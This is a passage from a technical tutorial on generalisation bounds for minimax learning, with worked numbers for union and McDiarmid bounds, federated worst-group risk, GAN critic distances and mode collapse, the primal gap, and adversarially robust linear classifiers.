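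r_S(w₀) − r(w₀) ≤ max over θ of [ r_S(w₀,θ) − r(w₀,θ) ]

Because the adversary overfits, this bracket is zero or more on average, which is why a small gap does not guarantee a small excess.

With a million models, a million adversary choices and 10,000 data points, the union bound over all 10¹² pairs gave an excess of at most 0.080. Applying the union bound separately to the million models, each paired with its best response θ_w, and to the million adversary choices, each paired with w₀, lowers this to 0.059, or about 0.030 for each bracket. Using the bound doesn't require knowing θ_w or w₀, as long as they are fixed before the data arrive.

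Although each model has only one loss, the losses in an infinite class can be more complicated than the models, because the best response θ_w may jump when w changes slightly. *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Jin and Li, 2021) addresses this problem for agents that learn from recorded decisions how much future reward to expect from each action. A good estimate for one step should match the reward received plus the estimate for the next step. The natural loss is the squared mismatch, but because the next step is partly random, squaring adds a spurious penalty for that randomness.

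The remedy is to add an adversary, which picks a helper function from a second class to predict the same target as closely as possible. The learner's loss is its own squared error minus the helper's. If the helper is good, its squared error comes only from the randomness in the target, so the subtraction removes that randomness from the learner's loss. Duan and colleagues show that some assumption of this kind, that the second class contains a good helper, is unavoidable. Without one, the excess error of any algorithm can grow with the number of states in the environment, even if the learner has only two candidate functions.

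Their proof uses the split described above, with each candidate facing its best helper in one part and the best candidate facing every helper in the other. Their main bound adds the Rademacher complexities of the candidates, the helpers and the next-step estimates. The helpers' complexity also enters the first part, where it controls how the best helper varies from one candidate to the next. An alternative version measures the class of best responses directly, and it is tighter when that class is simple, for instance when both players have finitely many options. Both versions also contain a term for helper classes too small to remove the randomness fully, and more data does not shrink this term.

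### From an equilibrium on the sample to one on fresh data

Some applications need the adversary's strategy as well as the model. The goal of training is then an approximate equilibrium of the empirical game, a pair (ŵ,θ̂) in which neither player can gain more than α by changing only its own strategy.

If r_S(w,θ) is within ε of r(w,θ) for every pair, the same pair is an approximate equilibrium on fresh data. For any other model w,

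r(ŵ,θ̂) ≤ r_S(ŵ,θ̂) + ε ≤ r_S(w,θ̂) + α + ε ≤ r(w,θ̂) + α + 2ε

so the learner can gain at most α + 2ε by switching. Reversing the inequalities gives the same limit for the adversary. With ε = 0.040 and α = 0.01, neither player can gain more than 0.09.

Lewis and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Adversarial Generalized Method of Moments*, use this argument to estimate causal effects from observational data. Economists often assume that a correct model's errors average to zero, even after weighting them by any function of certain observed variables. This gives infinitely many conditions, and it is hard to know which to check. Lewis and Syrgkanis let an adversary pick the weighting function, or a random mixture of functions, from a finite list. The learner's loss is the square of the average weighted error.

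Their learner takes gradient steps while the adversary puts more probability on the functions that expose the largest errors. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the two players' average play over T rounds is an α-approximate equilibrium on the sample, with α shrinking like 1/√T. Extending the guarantee to fresh data takes one extra step because the loss is the square of an average rather than an average. If no weighted error exceeds H in absolute value, squaring multiplies the margin by at most 2H.

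Squaring the average weighted error also weakens the guarantee at equilibrium. A correct model has zero loss against every weighting function, so the loss at a good equilibrium is close to zero. But a loss of 0.01 corresponds to an average weighted error of 0.1.

Lewis and Syrgkanis tested the method with neural networks, which violate the theorem's convexity assumption, so the theorem does not cover their experiments. In simulations with 1,000 data points, the method explained 89% of the variance of a sine curve in the median run, compared with 41% for an earlier neural network method. For a cubic, it explained only 21%.

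The transfer argument above uses the joint class, but we can avoid it here too by adding the two players' gains together. Their sum on fresh data is r(ŵ) − min over w of r(w,θ̂). Bounding the first term involves only pairing each model with the adversary's best response, and bounding the second involves only pairing each adversary's choice with the learner's best response. On the sample, the sum is at most 2α. With a million options each and α = 0.01, the sum on fresh data is at most 0.079, less than the earlier bound of 0.09 for each player.

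### The worst of fifty groups

Suppose that 50 hospitals each supply 2,000 scans, the learner has a million models, and r(w) is the error rate of model w at its worst hospital. There are 50 million pairs. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give a margin of

√( ln(2 × 50,000,000 / 0.05) / (2 × 2,000) ) ≈ 0.073

with 95% confidence. If the learner's model has a highest sample error rate of 12%, its true worst error rate is between 4.7% and 19.3%. A single hospital with 2,000 scans would have a margin of 0.066, so guarding against the worst of fifty costs very little, provided that each hospital supplies its own 2,000 scans. (A learner that can decide which hospital to sample next can manage with fewer in total.)

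Doubling the margin bounds the excess worst-case risk by 0.146. Bounding the excess in two parts gives a tighter total of 0.110, with 0.066 for a million models, each at its true worst hospital, and 0.044 for the best model at all fifty hospitals.

With infinitely many models we need McDiarmid's inequality. The obvious way to apply it, treating the 100,000 scans as independent data points, gives a correct but nearly useless bound. Replacing one scan changes its hospital's error rate, and therefore Φ(S), by at most 1/2,000. The squares of these limits add up to 100,000/2,000² = 0.025, so the 95% deviation term is √(0.025 × ln 20 / 2), or about 0.19.

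Alternatively, we can apply the inequality to each hospital separately, with a failure probability of 0.05/50 for each, and combine the results with the union bound. The deviation term is then √(ln 1000 / 4000), or about 0.042. The first approach would need about 22 times as many scans to match this. It is looser because McDiarmid's inequality allows for changes to all 100,000 scans adding up. Here they can't, because each scan affects only its own hospital's average, and the maximum is just one of those averages. For k hospitals, the deviation term grows like √k in the first approach and like √(ln k) in the second.

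A third way uses the bundles from the first section, each containing one scan from every hospital. Replacing a bundle can change all fifty error rates, but each by at most 1/2,000, so the maximum also changes by at most 1/2,000. With 2,000 bundles, the deviation term is 0.027 however many hospitals there are. The number of hospitals still affects the bound through the mean of Φ(S), which covers all the hospitals at once.

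To compare the totals we need a bound on the mean. For N fixed pairs and n scans per hospital, Hoeffding's lemma bounds it by √(ln N / 2n). The three approaches then give these one-sided margins for the million models:

| Treatment of the data | Deviation term | Bound on the mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 separate scans | 0.19 | 0.067 | 0.26 |
| One hospital at a time | 0.042 | 0.059 | 0.10 |
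| 2,000 bundles | 0.027 | 0.067 | 0.094 |

All three are worse than the one-sided union bound, which gives 0.072, so there is no reason to use McDiarmid's inequality when the options are few enough to count. With an infinite class of models, the union bound gives no finite bound, while the deviation terms in the table do not change.

### Groups of different sizes

*Agnostic Federated Learning* generalises the hospital-by-hospital argument to groups of different sizes and to an adversary who chooses any mixture of them. Let λ_k be the weight on hospital k, m_k the number of scans it supplies and m the total. For a fixed mixture, replacing one scan from hospital k changes the weighted loss by at most λ_k/m_k. The sum of squares in McDiarmid's inequality is then Σ λ_k²/m_k, which the paper writes as s(λ)/m, where

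s(λ) = m Σ λ_k²/m_k

is the skewness. The proof applies McDiarmid's inequality to each of K mixtures on a grid, chosen so that every mixture the adversary might use is within ε of one of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of every model on every mixture λ is at most its sample value plus

2R(λ) + ε + √( s(λ) ln(K/δ) / 2m )

Here R(λ) is a Rademacher complexity in which each scan counts according to its hospital's weight. Taking the largest value over the mixtures gives the worst-case guarantee.

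Dividing the total sample size m by the skewness s(λ) gives the effective sample size. If the mixture matches the hospitals' shares of the data, s(λ) is 1 and the effective sample size is m. If the adversary puts all the weight on one hospital, s(λ) is 1 divided by that hospital's share. With fifty equal hospitals this is 50, so 100,000 scans give an effective sample size of 2,000. If the grid consists of the fifty single-hospital mixtures, ε is zero and the last term is 0.042, as before.

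The last term is often small by comparison. In this example, for 0-or-1 losses from a class with VC dimension 10, the paper's bound on the complexity term 2R(λ) is 0.32.

A grid over all possible mixtures would be a mistake here. The paper suggests ε = 1/√m, about 0.003. With fifty hospitals, a grid that fine has more than e²⁵⁰ points, and the last term is at least 0.25. The grid is also unnecessary, because the worst mixture is always a single hospital. *DRFLM* (2022), also on federated learning, avoids the grid by bounding each client's loss separately and taking a union bound over the clients. Any weighted average of those bounds is a bound for the corresponding mixture, so a single event covers all mixtures.

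For other shared adversaries, the worst choice may lie anywhere, so a grid is useful. *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning* (Sun and Wei, 2022) extends the argument to any adversary whose choices form a closed and bounded set, as long as a small change in θ changes the loss only slightly. The proof applies McDiarmid's inequality at each grid point, with the maximum taken over models alone, and uses the smoothness of the loss to cover the choices between grid points. The mixture bound is a special case of this result.

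These bounds don't help a learner that minimises the wrong quantity, such as the average loss over pooled data. *Agnostic Federated Learning* gives an example with two equally large groups and a single possible input, where the model must predict the probability of each of two labels. In one group the label is always 1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Minimising the average logarithmic loss over the pooled data gives label 0 a probability of 1/4, so the second group's loss is 0.84. A model that gives both labels a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 in each group, so its worst-group loss is 0.14 lower, and this difference remains even with unlimited data.

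The opposite risk is that a tiny group dominates training because its error rate is badly estimated. The paper's algorithm therefore subtracts a penalty from the adversary's objective, and this penalty grows as the chosen mixture becomes more skewed. The adversary can then concentrate on a small group only if the group's loss is high enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty also weakens the protection for the smallest groups.

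## How does the adversary's range of choices enter the bound?

Giving the adversary more choices never lowers the worst-case risk r(w), so a low value of r(w) becomes a stronger guarantee. But r_S(w) also becomes a less reliable estimate of r(w), because the adversary has more ways to exploit chance features of the sample. This effect was small in the example of fifty hospitals. In a GAN, the adversary chooses among neural networks, or in idealised versions among all functions, and a reliable estimate can require far more data.

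*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on the theory of deep learning, describes the same trade-off for GANs. A stronger critic detects more differences between real and generated images, but needs more data and is harder to train.

### What the critics measure

Let the critic D_θ give each image x a score between 0 and 1, and let G_w(y) be the image that the generator w makes from noise y. We can use the loss

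f(w,θ;z) = ( 1 + D_θ(x) − D_θ(G_w(y)) ) / 2

so that r(w) = 1/2 + d(w)/2, where

d(w) = max over θ of [ E D_θ(x) − E D_θ(G_w(y)) ]

Here the critic distance d(w) is the largest difference, over all critics in the class, between the average scores of real and generated images. We assume that the class contains 1 − D whenever it contains a critic D, so d(w) is never negative. A perfect generator has d(w) = 0 and r(w) = 1/2.

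The meaning of a small critic distance d(w) depends on the set of critics. If the critics are all functions with values between 0 and 1, d(w) is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of images. If the critics are all functions whose scores for any two images differ by at most the distance between those images, d(w) is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

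*Graph-based Discriminators* (2019) compares two extreme classes of critics on a finite set of points. Suppose there are 1,000 possible images, all equally likely in reality, and a generator produces only 500 of them, each equally often. A critic that can score any set of images as real can choose the 500 missing ones, which gives a distance of 0.5. A critic that can pick out only one image finds a difference of just 0.001.

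Now suppose the generator is perfect, so the true distance is zero, and we compare 100 real images with 100 generated ones. The unrestricted critic picks whichever images happen to be more common in the real sample, which gives a sample distance of about 0.91. Reducing this to 0.1 takes about 32,000 images of each kind. For the single-image critics, the sample distance is only about 0.02 with 100 images of each kind.

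### Unrestricted critics

The unrestricted critic does much worse on real images, which are not limited to a list of 1,000 possibilities. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, take the real distribution to be a high-dimensional Gaussian, scaled so that a typical draw has length 1. They prove that the Wasserstein distance between this distribution and a sample from it is at least 1.1, unless the sample size grows faster than any polynomial in the dimension.

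Independent draws in many dimensions are almost always far apart. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and in that many dimensions two draws are about 1.41 apart. The chance that they are within 1.1 of each other is below 10⁻⁷⁰. No realistic sample will contain a point close to a fresh draw, so turning the sample into the true distribution means moving nearly all the probability a long way.

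This causes two opposite errors. If the generator is perfect, the true distance is 0, but the distance between a real sample and a generated sample is above 1. If the generator simply replays the training images, the distance on the sample is close to 0, but the true distance is at least 1.1. A learner that minimises r_S(w) would therefore select the generator that memorised its data over the perfect one.

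With unrestricted critics, the original GAN loss measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is at most log 2. Arora and colleagues show that the divergence between a Gaussian and any finite sample from it equals this maximum, because a critic can give the sampled points one score and everything else another.

### Critics with a limited number of parameters

In practice the critic is a neural network of fixed size. Arora and colleagues call the resulting critic distance the neural net distance, and prove that for a critic with p parameters, about p log(p/ε)/ε² samples are enough to estimate it to within ε. The number of samples needed also depends on the range of the loss, and on the logarithm of how fast the score can change with the parameters.

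The proof puts a finite grid over the critics, like the grids over the adversary's choices in federated learning.

1. Suppose the parameters lie in a ball of radius 1, and moving them by a distance η changes any score by at most Lη. About (3/η)^p grid points are enough to put every critic within η of one of them.

2. Choose η = ε/(4L). Replacing a critic with its nearest grid point then changes r_S(w,θ) and r(w,θ) by at most ε/4 each, or ε/2 together.

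3. Apply Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to the grid, allowing an error of ε/2 at each point. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total error is at most ε for every critic if

   n ≥ (2/ε²) × [ p ln(12L/ε) + ln(2/δ) ]

The required n is roughly proportional to p. The constant L matters little, since raising it from 1,000 to 1,000,000 increases n by about 60% when ε = 0.1.

Even so, with a million parameters, L = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula requires 2.3 billion images. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 60,000, which is enough for a critic with about 25 parameters. The result shows that the number of images needed is polynomial for a restricted critic but not for an unrestricted one. It doesn't explain why a GAN trained on 60,000 images works.

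### Why the size of the generator class drops out

The calculation above is for a fixed generator, and a learner chooses the generator using the data. In the previous section, this meant measuring the joint class of all pairs (w,θ). A GAN can avoid that because its loss splits into a part that involves only real images and a part that involves only generated ones. Suppose we can draw as much noise as we like, so that the average score of the generated images is exact. The sampling error for a pair (w,θ) is then

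r_S(w,θ) − r(w,θ) = ( average of D_θ(x_i) − E D_θ(x) ) / 2

which doesn't depend on w. If the error is small for every critic, it is small for every generator as well, and the two players cannot cooperate to fit the noise.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs*, turn this into a bound on the excess. If the learned generator ŵ is within α of the smallest critic distance on the sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

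d(ŵ) − min over w of d(w) ≤ 4R + 2Δ √( 2 ln(1/δ) / n ) + α

where R is the Rademacher complexity of the critics alone and Δ is the largest score in absolute value. The class of generators can be as large as we like, and may even include generators that memorise the sample. That is possible because the critics who fail to tell a sample from the true distribution also set the standard by which the bound judges the generator.

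If the noise sample is limited, the generator class matters again. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) has a separate term for the fluctuations of the generated images, measured over all combinations of a critic and a generator. Drawing more noise takes only computing time, though, while real images may be scarce.

### What a limited critic misses

If n images are enough for every critic with p parameters to estimate its average score accurately, then a generator that produces only those n images will fool every such critic. In the example above, a list of 2.3 billion images keeps r(w) at 0.6 or below against all critics with a million parameters, however many kinds of image the real distribution contains. Arora and colleagues point out that giving the critic more real images doesn't help, because its number of parameters limits it.

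This is the theoretical version of mode collapse, a common failure in which a GAN produces convincing images with little variety. The bound on r(w) still holds for such a generator, but the adversary in the bound is too weak to detect the missing images.

A related theorem by Arora and colleagues concerns generator networks that can be made to output something close to any single image. They prove that a mixture of about p log(p/ε)/ε² such networks can fool every critic with p parameters to within ε, whatever the real distribution is. The proof essentially consists of drawing real images at random and assigning one to each network, so a mixture that wins the game may be no more than a memorised sample.

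Mixtures can still help in training. On CIFAR-10, Arora and colleagues trained five generators against five critics and raised the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, from 7.16 to 7.72. A single GAN of about the same total size reached 7.34, and real images score 11.24.

Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang followed up by using the birthday paradox to test for missing variety. If a generator has a million equally likely images, a batch of about 1,200 will contain a repeat half the time. Frequent near-duplicates in small batches therefore indicate that the generator produces few distinct images. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, consider this convincing evidence that GANs lose variety.

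One response is that limited critics may be good enough. Arora and colleagues suggest that if human vision works like a network of moderate size, images that fool such critics will look realistic to people, even if the GAN has not learned the true distribution. This defence is reasonable for making pictures but weaker for, say, producing artificial patient records that include rare diseases.

### How weak can a critic be?

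Zhang and colleagues prove that critics consisting of a single neuron can, in principle, tell apart any two distributions on a bounded set of images. Each neuron computes max(v·x + b, 0) for some weights v and offset b. If every such neuron has the same average output under two distributions, so does every weighted sum of neurons. These sums can approximate any continuous function, so the distributions must be equal.

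The sampling error is also small. For 10,000 images of length at most 1, the bound on the excess critic distance at 95% confidence is about 0.13, compared with scores of up to 1.41. The bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

But real training never reaches a distance of exactly zero. Suppose it takes a weighted sum of neurons with total weight 1,000 to tell two distributions apart. A critic distance of 0.001 then only guarantees that the sum's averages under the two distributions differ by at most 1. If the sum has values between 0 and 1, this guarantee is worthless because it holds for any two distributions.

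Zhang and colleagues work out how much this matters in d dimensions, using a variant of the Wasserstein distance that also limits the size of the scores. Their bound on this distance shrinks like n to the power −1/(d+3), ignoring logarithms, so halving it takes 2^(d+3) times as much data, or 8,192 times for d = 10. Training directly on this stronger distance would be about as slow, so the slow rate comes from the choice of distance and not from the single-neuron critics. The weaker critic distance halves with four times as much data.

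The same weakness may explain why researchers had seen a GAN's loss improve while its likelihood on test data, a traditional measure of how well a model predicts that data, got worse. Zhang and colleagues show that the critic distance bounds likelihood if weighted sums of critics can reproduce the logarithm of the ratio between the true and generated densities. Real images tend to occupy thin regions of the space of all images, where this ratio can be enormous or undefined, which makes the bound useless.

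### Matching the critics to the generators

Bai and colleagues avoid the dilemma by choosing critics that are good at telling apart the distributions a particular class of generators can produce, but not necessarily distributions in general. They call the property they want restricted approximability, which means that a small critic distance implies a small Wasserstein distance whenever both distributions belong to the class.

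The guarantee for single-neuron critics deteriorates exponentially with the dimension d when the distributions are arbitrary, but restricting them to Gaussians improves it. If both distributions are Gaussian, with bounded means and well-conditioned covariances, the critic distance is smaller than the Wasserstein distance by a factor of at most about √d. This factor arises because a neuron depends on the data only through its projection onto one direction, while two Gaussians can differ a little in every direction at once. Combining the √d factor with a Rademacher complexity of about √(d/n) gives an error of about d/√n, so the data needed grows like d².

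Bai and colleagues assume that neural network generators are invertible, so the noise can be recovered from the image. The critics are then networks that can compute log p(x) − log q(x) for any two distributions p and q in the class. The average of this score under p minus its average under q equals the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between them, a standard measure of how much distributions differ. A small critic distance therefore means that p and q are close. The critic needs only about one more layer than the generator.

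The bound on the Wasserstein distance is proportional to the square root of the sum of the training error and a sampling error of about √(d⁴ log n / n). Because the square root is taken twice, halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data once the training error is negligible, but this factor doesn't grow with the dimension. Bai and colleagues also extend the result to generators whose images occupy a thin region of the space, by adding a little Gaussian noise to both distributions before comparing them.

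This is consistent with the earlier result that a list of memorised images can fool any critic of limited size, because an invertible network with bounded weights cannot produce a finite list of images. However, the main theorems also require the real distribution to come from such a network, and nobody knows whether that holds for photographs. Some restriction is still unavoidable. Bai and colleagues note that arbitrary networks could probably generate pseudorandom output that no efficient critic can tell from true randomness.

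Bai and colleagues trained small GANs on points along a circle and a spiral. The critic distance and the Wasserstein distance fell together, even with ordinary critics that were not built to match the generators. Bai and colleagues conjecture that mode collapse in practice comes more from poor optimisation than from a shortage of data. The experiments are consistent with this, but they used two-dimensional data, where the Wasserstein distance is easy to estimate, and results on photographs may differ.

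*Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) relaxes the earlier assumptions by allowing wide, expressive networks for both players and not requiring the generator to be invertible.

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* separates the critics used in training from a benchmark class, the functions used to judge the result. We can get from the benchmark distance on fresh data to the training distance on the sample by replacing the true distribution with the sample and then the benchmark class with the training critics, or by making the same replacements in the opposite order. Both routes are valid, so the error from the real data depends on whichever class has sample averages that fluctuate less. A very large critic class therefore does not increase this term if the benchmark class is modest.

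The result also includes a term for how well the generators can match the sample. A generator that memorises the sample would make this term zero, so a small bound doesn't mean the GAN produces anything new.

### A small gap and a bad model

So far, the danger has been that r_S(w) is too low because the learner has memorised the data. A shared adversary can also make r_S(w) too high for good models. The generalisation gap r(w) − r_S(w) is then negative for those models, and the learner can choose a poor model instead.

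Ozdaglar and colleagues construct a game in which this happens at every sample size. The learner picks w between 0 and 1, the adversary picks θ between −λn and λn for some large constant λ, and the loss is

f(w,θ;z) = w²/2 − w + w ( zθ − θ²/(2n²) )

Each z is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, with the extreme tails cut off. This loss can fall outside 0 to 1. The adversary's choice affects the loss only through the last term, which is multiplied by w, so a learner who picks w = 0 is unaffected by the adversary.

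On fresh data, zθ averages to zero and only the penalty θ²/(2n²) remains, so the adversary's best choice is θ = 0. The worst-case risk is therefore r(w) = w²/2 − w. The best model is w = 1, with a risk of −1/2.

On the sample, let ξ be the sum of the n values of z, which is very nearly a standard Gaussian variable. The average of z is ξ/n, and the adversary now maximises

w ( ξθ/n − θ²/(2n²) )

The best choice is θ = nξ, which adds wξ²/2 to the loss. Therefore

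r_S(w) = w²/2 − w + wξ²/2

This is never below r(w). The average of z shrinks like 1/n, but the adversary's range grows like n, so the two effects cancel exactly and more data doesn't help.

The learner minimises r_S(w) by choosing w_S = 1 − ξ²/2, or 0 if that is negative. Its excess worst-case risk is (1 − w_S)²/2, which equals ξ⁴/8 or 1/2, whichever is smaller. These are the results for a few values of ξ:

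| ξ | w_S | r_S(w_S) | r(w_S) | Gap | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.500 | −0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | −0.383 | −0.492 | −0.109 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.375 | −0.250 | 0.125 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

When |ξ| exceeds 1.41, which happens about 16% of the time, the learner chooses w = 0 and gets none of the benefit. Averaging over the Gaussian distribution of ξ gives a mean gap of about −0.101 and a mean excess of about 0.135, whatever the sample size.

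Ozdaglar and colleagues prove only that the mean excess is at least 0.02. Their proof mistakenly uses 0.05 where the preceding step gives 0.005, but the stated bound is true because the actual value is much larger.

### Why this cannot happen without an adversary

In ordinary minimisation, the sample average of the loss for a fixed model has the right mean. So E r_S(w₀) = r(w₀) for the best model w₀. The learner's minimum on the sample is at most r_S(w₀), which gives

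E [ min over w of r_S(w) ] ≤ r(w₀)

The expected excess of the empirical minimiser equals its expected gap plus the difference between the two sides of this inequality. That difference is never positive, so a small expected gap guarantees a small expected excess.

With a shared adversary, E r_S(w₀) can exceed r(w₀), because the mean of a maximum can be higher than the maximum of the means. In the example, the difference is 1/2, and the average minimum on the sample is 0.236 above the true minimum. Adding 0.236 to the gap of −0.101 gives the excess of 0.135. Ozdaglar and colleagues note that a per-example adversary doesn't cause this failure, since the game then reduces to ordinary minimisation.

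They also give a GAN version. Suppose the critics are unrestricted, all the candidate generators are fairly close to the perfect one, and the sample size is polynomial in the dimension. Then the real images and the generated images are almost certainly far apart, so a critic can score every real image 1 and every generated image 0. With the loss used earlier in this section, r_S(w) is 1 for every candidate, although the perfect generator has r(w) = 1/2. The learner therefore has no reason, based on the sample, to prefer the perfect generator to any other.

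### The primal gap and two measures of capacity

As a remedy, Ozdaglar and colleagues propose comparing each risk with its own minimum. They define the primal gap of a model as its excess worst-case risk, r(w) − min r, and the sample version as r_S(w) − min r_S. The generalisation error of the primal gap is the expected difference between the two, which equals the ordinary generalisation gap plus the expected shift in the minimum, E[min r_S − min r]. If a learner minimises r_S exactly, the sample version is zero, so this error equals the expected excess worst-case risk.

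The bounds on the two parts depend on how far the adversary must move from θ = 0 to reach a best response. The population capacity C_p is the distance from 0 to the closest best response on fresh data, maximised over all models. The empirical capacity C_e is the same distance for best responses on a sample, maximised over all models and all possible samples. In the example, C_p is 0 because θ = 0 is always a best response on fresh data, while C_e is λn.

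C_p enters the bound on the ordinary gap, along with the stability of the training algorithm. C_e controls the shift in the minimum. If the loss is smooth and concave in θ, then

E [ min r_S − min r ] ≤ 4 L C_e / √n

where L is how fast the loss against the best model w₀ can change with θ.

A simple case shows where this form comes from. Suppose the loss is θ·z, where z has mean zero and length about L, and the adversary chooses θ with length at most C. The adversary's best expected score on fresh data is zero. On a sample of n points, its best score is C times the length of the average of z, or about CL/√n, so its gain from sampling noise grows in proportion to C.

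The general proof replaces the adversary's exact best response to w₀ on the sample with an approximate one, found by s steps of gradient ascent from θ = 0.

1. If ℓ bounds how fast the gradient of the loss can change with θ, the approximate response falls short of the best one by at most ℓC_e²/s.

2. Replacing one data point moves the approximate response by at most 2sL/(nℓ), because each step uses the average gradient over the sample, where one point has a weight of 1/n.

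3. A response that depends so little on any one point cannot overfit much. On average, its loss on the sample exceeds its loss on fresh data by at most 2sL²/(nℓ).

More steps reduce the first error and increase the second. The number of steps that minimises their sum gives a total of about 2.8 LC_e/√n, and the theorem uses the larger constant 4.

In the example, L is about λ log n/√n and C_e is λn, so the bound grows like log n. The true shift is 0.236 at every sample size, so the bound is too large only by a factor of order log n. Ozdaglar and colleagues also construct a game in which L and C_e stay constant as n grows, and the bound for that game is tight up to a factor of log² n.

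GAN critics can behave similarly. Ozdaglar and colleagues analyse a critic that is a weighted sum of fixed image features, with more features than sample images. Against the perfect generator, the best critic on fresh data scores every image 1/2, which it can do with all its feature weights at zero. On the sample, the critic can separate the real and generated images perfectly, but only with weights whose length grows at least like √n, so the bound 4LC_e/√n doesn't shrink with more data. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a critic that took ten training steps per generator step ended up with much larger weights than one that took a single step.

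Narrowing the adversary's range can therefore help the learner. Suppose we limit θ in the example to between −0.1n and 0.1n. The worst-case risk of every model stays the same, because the range still includes θ = 0. But the adversary can exploit the noise much less, and the mean excess falls from 0.135 to about 0.005.

This works because we know the best response on fresh data. In most games we don't, and if a limit on the adversary's choices excludes the best response, it lowers r(w) itself. The learner then trains against a weaker adversary than it will face. The same problem arises when a GAN critic has too few parameters and overlooks half of the images.

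## What changes when the adversary attacks each example separately?

An attacker who alters each X-ray separately is easier to analyse than one who makes a single choice for all of them, because r_S(w) is again a plain average, now of the attacked loss f_max(w;z). Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to any model fixed in advance, however many ways the attacker can alter an image.

When the adversary attacks each example separately, a fixed model's average attacked loss on the sample is an unbiased estimate of its expected attacked loss. This holds for the best model w₀, so a small generalisation gap again implies a small excess risk. The remaining difficulty is that the learner chooses its model using the sample. The standard guarantee still holds, with the Rademacher complexity of the attacked losses replacing that of the joint class.

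The gap can be large in practice. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who could change every pixel value slightly. The network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of the attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% without an attack. For a fixed model, 50,000 training images would leave a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so nearly all of the gap comes from fitting the model to those images. (The attack was a series of gradient steps, which can miss the worst alteration, so the true figure may be below 47%.)

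### The attacked margin of a linear classifier

For linear classifiers, the attacker's best move has a simple formula. The label y is +1 for pneumonia and −1 otherwise, and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss falls as the margin rises.

The attacker may change each of the d pixel values by at most γ and wants the margin as low as possible. Changing pixel value j by δ_j changes the margin by y w_j δ_j, and the pixels do not interact. The best attack therefore moves every pixel value by the full γ in whichever direction lowers the margin, which costs the classifier γ|w_j| each time. Adding these up gives

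attacked margin = y(w·x) − γ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

A different limit on the attack leads to a different norm of the weights. If the attacker may move the image by a length of at most ρ, the best move is parallel to w and reduces the margin by ρ times the length of w. In general, the margin falls by the maximum size of the attack times the dual norm of the weights, which is the largest value of w·δ over all changes δ of size 1.

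Against a linear classifier, the best attack on an image depends only on the image's label, so an attacker who uses one fixed alteration for each class does as much damage as one who chooses an alteration for each image.

The drop in the margin depends strongly on how w spreads its weight. Suppose colour images have 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, and γ = 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. If w has length 1 and spreads its weight evenly, ‖w‖₁ is 55.4 and the margin falls by 1.74. If w has length 1 but puts all its weight on one pixel value, the margin falls by only 0.031.

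### How much complexity the attack adds

The attack subtracts γ‖w‖₁ from every margin. In the Rademacher complexity, this term is multiplied by the average of n random signs, which is about 0.8/√n in size. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, turn this into matching upper and lower bounds. Let R be the complexity of the ordinary margins and R_att that of the attacked ones, for all weight vectors of length at most W. Then ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W√d, and

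max( R, cγW√d/√n ) ≤ R_att ≤ R + γW√d/√n

where c is a constant, about 0.8 for large n. As in the earlier linear example, the contraction lemma carries the upper bound over to the losses.

Adding the two contributions gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, Yin and colleagues write R_att as the average length of u − v, where u comes from the images and v from the attack. Flipping all the random signs does not change their distribution, so R_att is also the average length of u + v. By the triangle inequality, the lengths of u − v and u + v add up to at least twice the length of u, and at least twice the length of v. R_att is therefore at least as large as either contribution alone, so an attack never makes the class simpler.

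The factor √d comes from limiting the Euclidean length of w. If we limit ‖w‖₁ to W, the extra term is γW/√n, which doesn't depend on d. For a limit on ‖w‖ₚ with p between 1 and 2, Yin and colleagues get a factor of d^(1 − 1/p).

Now take d = 3,072, γ = 8/255 and n = 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10's training set. For weights of length at most 1, the extra term is at most 0.0078. If a typical pixel value is 0.5, a typical image has length 27.7, and R is at most 27.7/√50,000, or about 0.124. The attack therefore adds only about 6% to this bound, despite the factor √d, because the length of an image also grows like √d when the brightness of its pixels stays the same. The ratio of the extra term to the bound on R is γ divided by the typical pixel value.

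An ℓ1 limit of 1 would cut the extra term to 0.00014, but it would also exclude most weight vectors of length 1. Including them all would require a limit of 55.4, which would bring the extra term back to 0.0078. The ℓ1 limit therefore helps only if a classifier that relies on few pixels is accurate enough.

For linear classifiers on photographs, these bounds do not come close to predicting the gap that Schmidt and colleagues saw with a neural network. The attack has a larger effect on the margins, which it lowers by up to 1.74, so the learner has to find weights that separate the classes much more clearly.

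### Experiments on handwritten digits

Yin and colleagues tested the role of the ℓ1 norm on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They trained linear classifiers on only 1,000 random images, to make the gap between attacked training and test error easy to see, and ran each setting ten times with fresh draws. An ℓ1 penalty on the weights reduced this gap, and a heavier penalty reduced it more. The same happened for a four-layer network trained on all of MNIST. But a smaller gap does not guarantee a lower attacked test error, because the penalty can also raise the training error.

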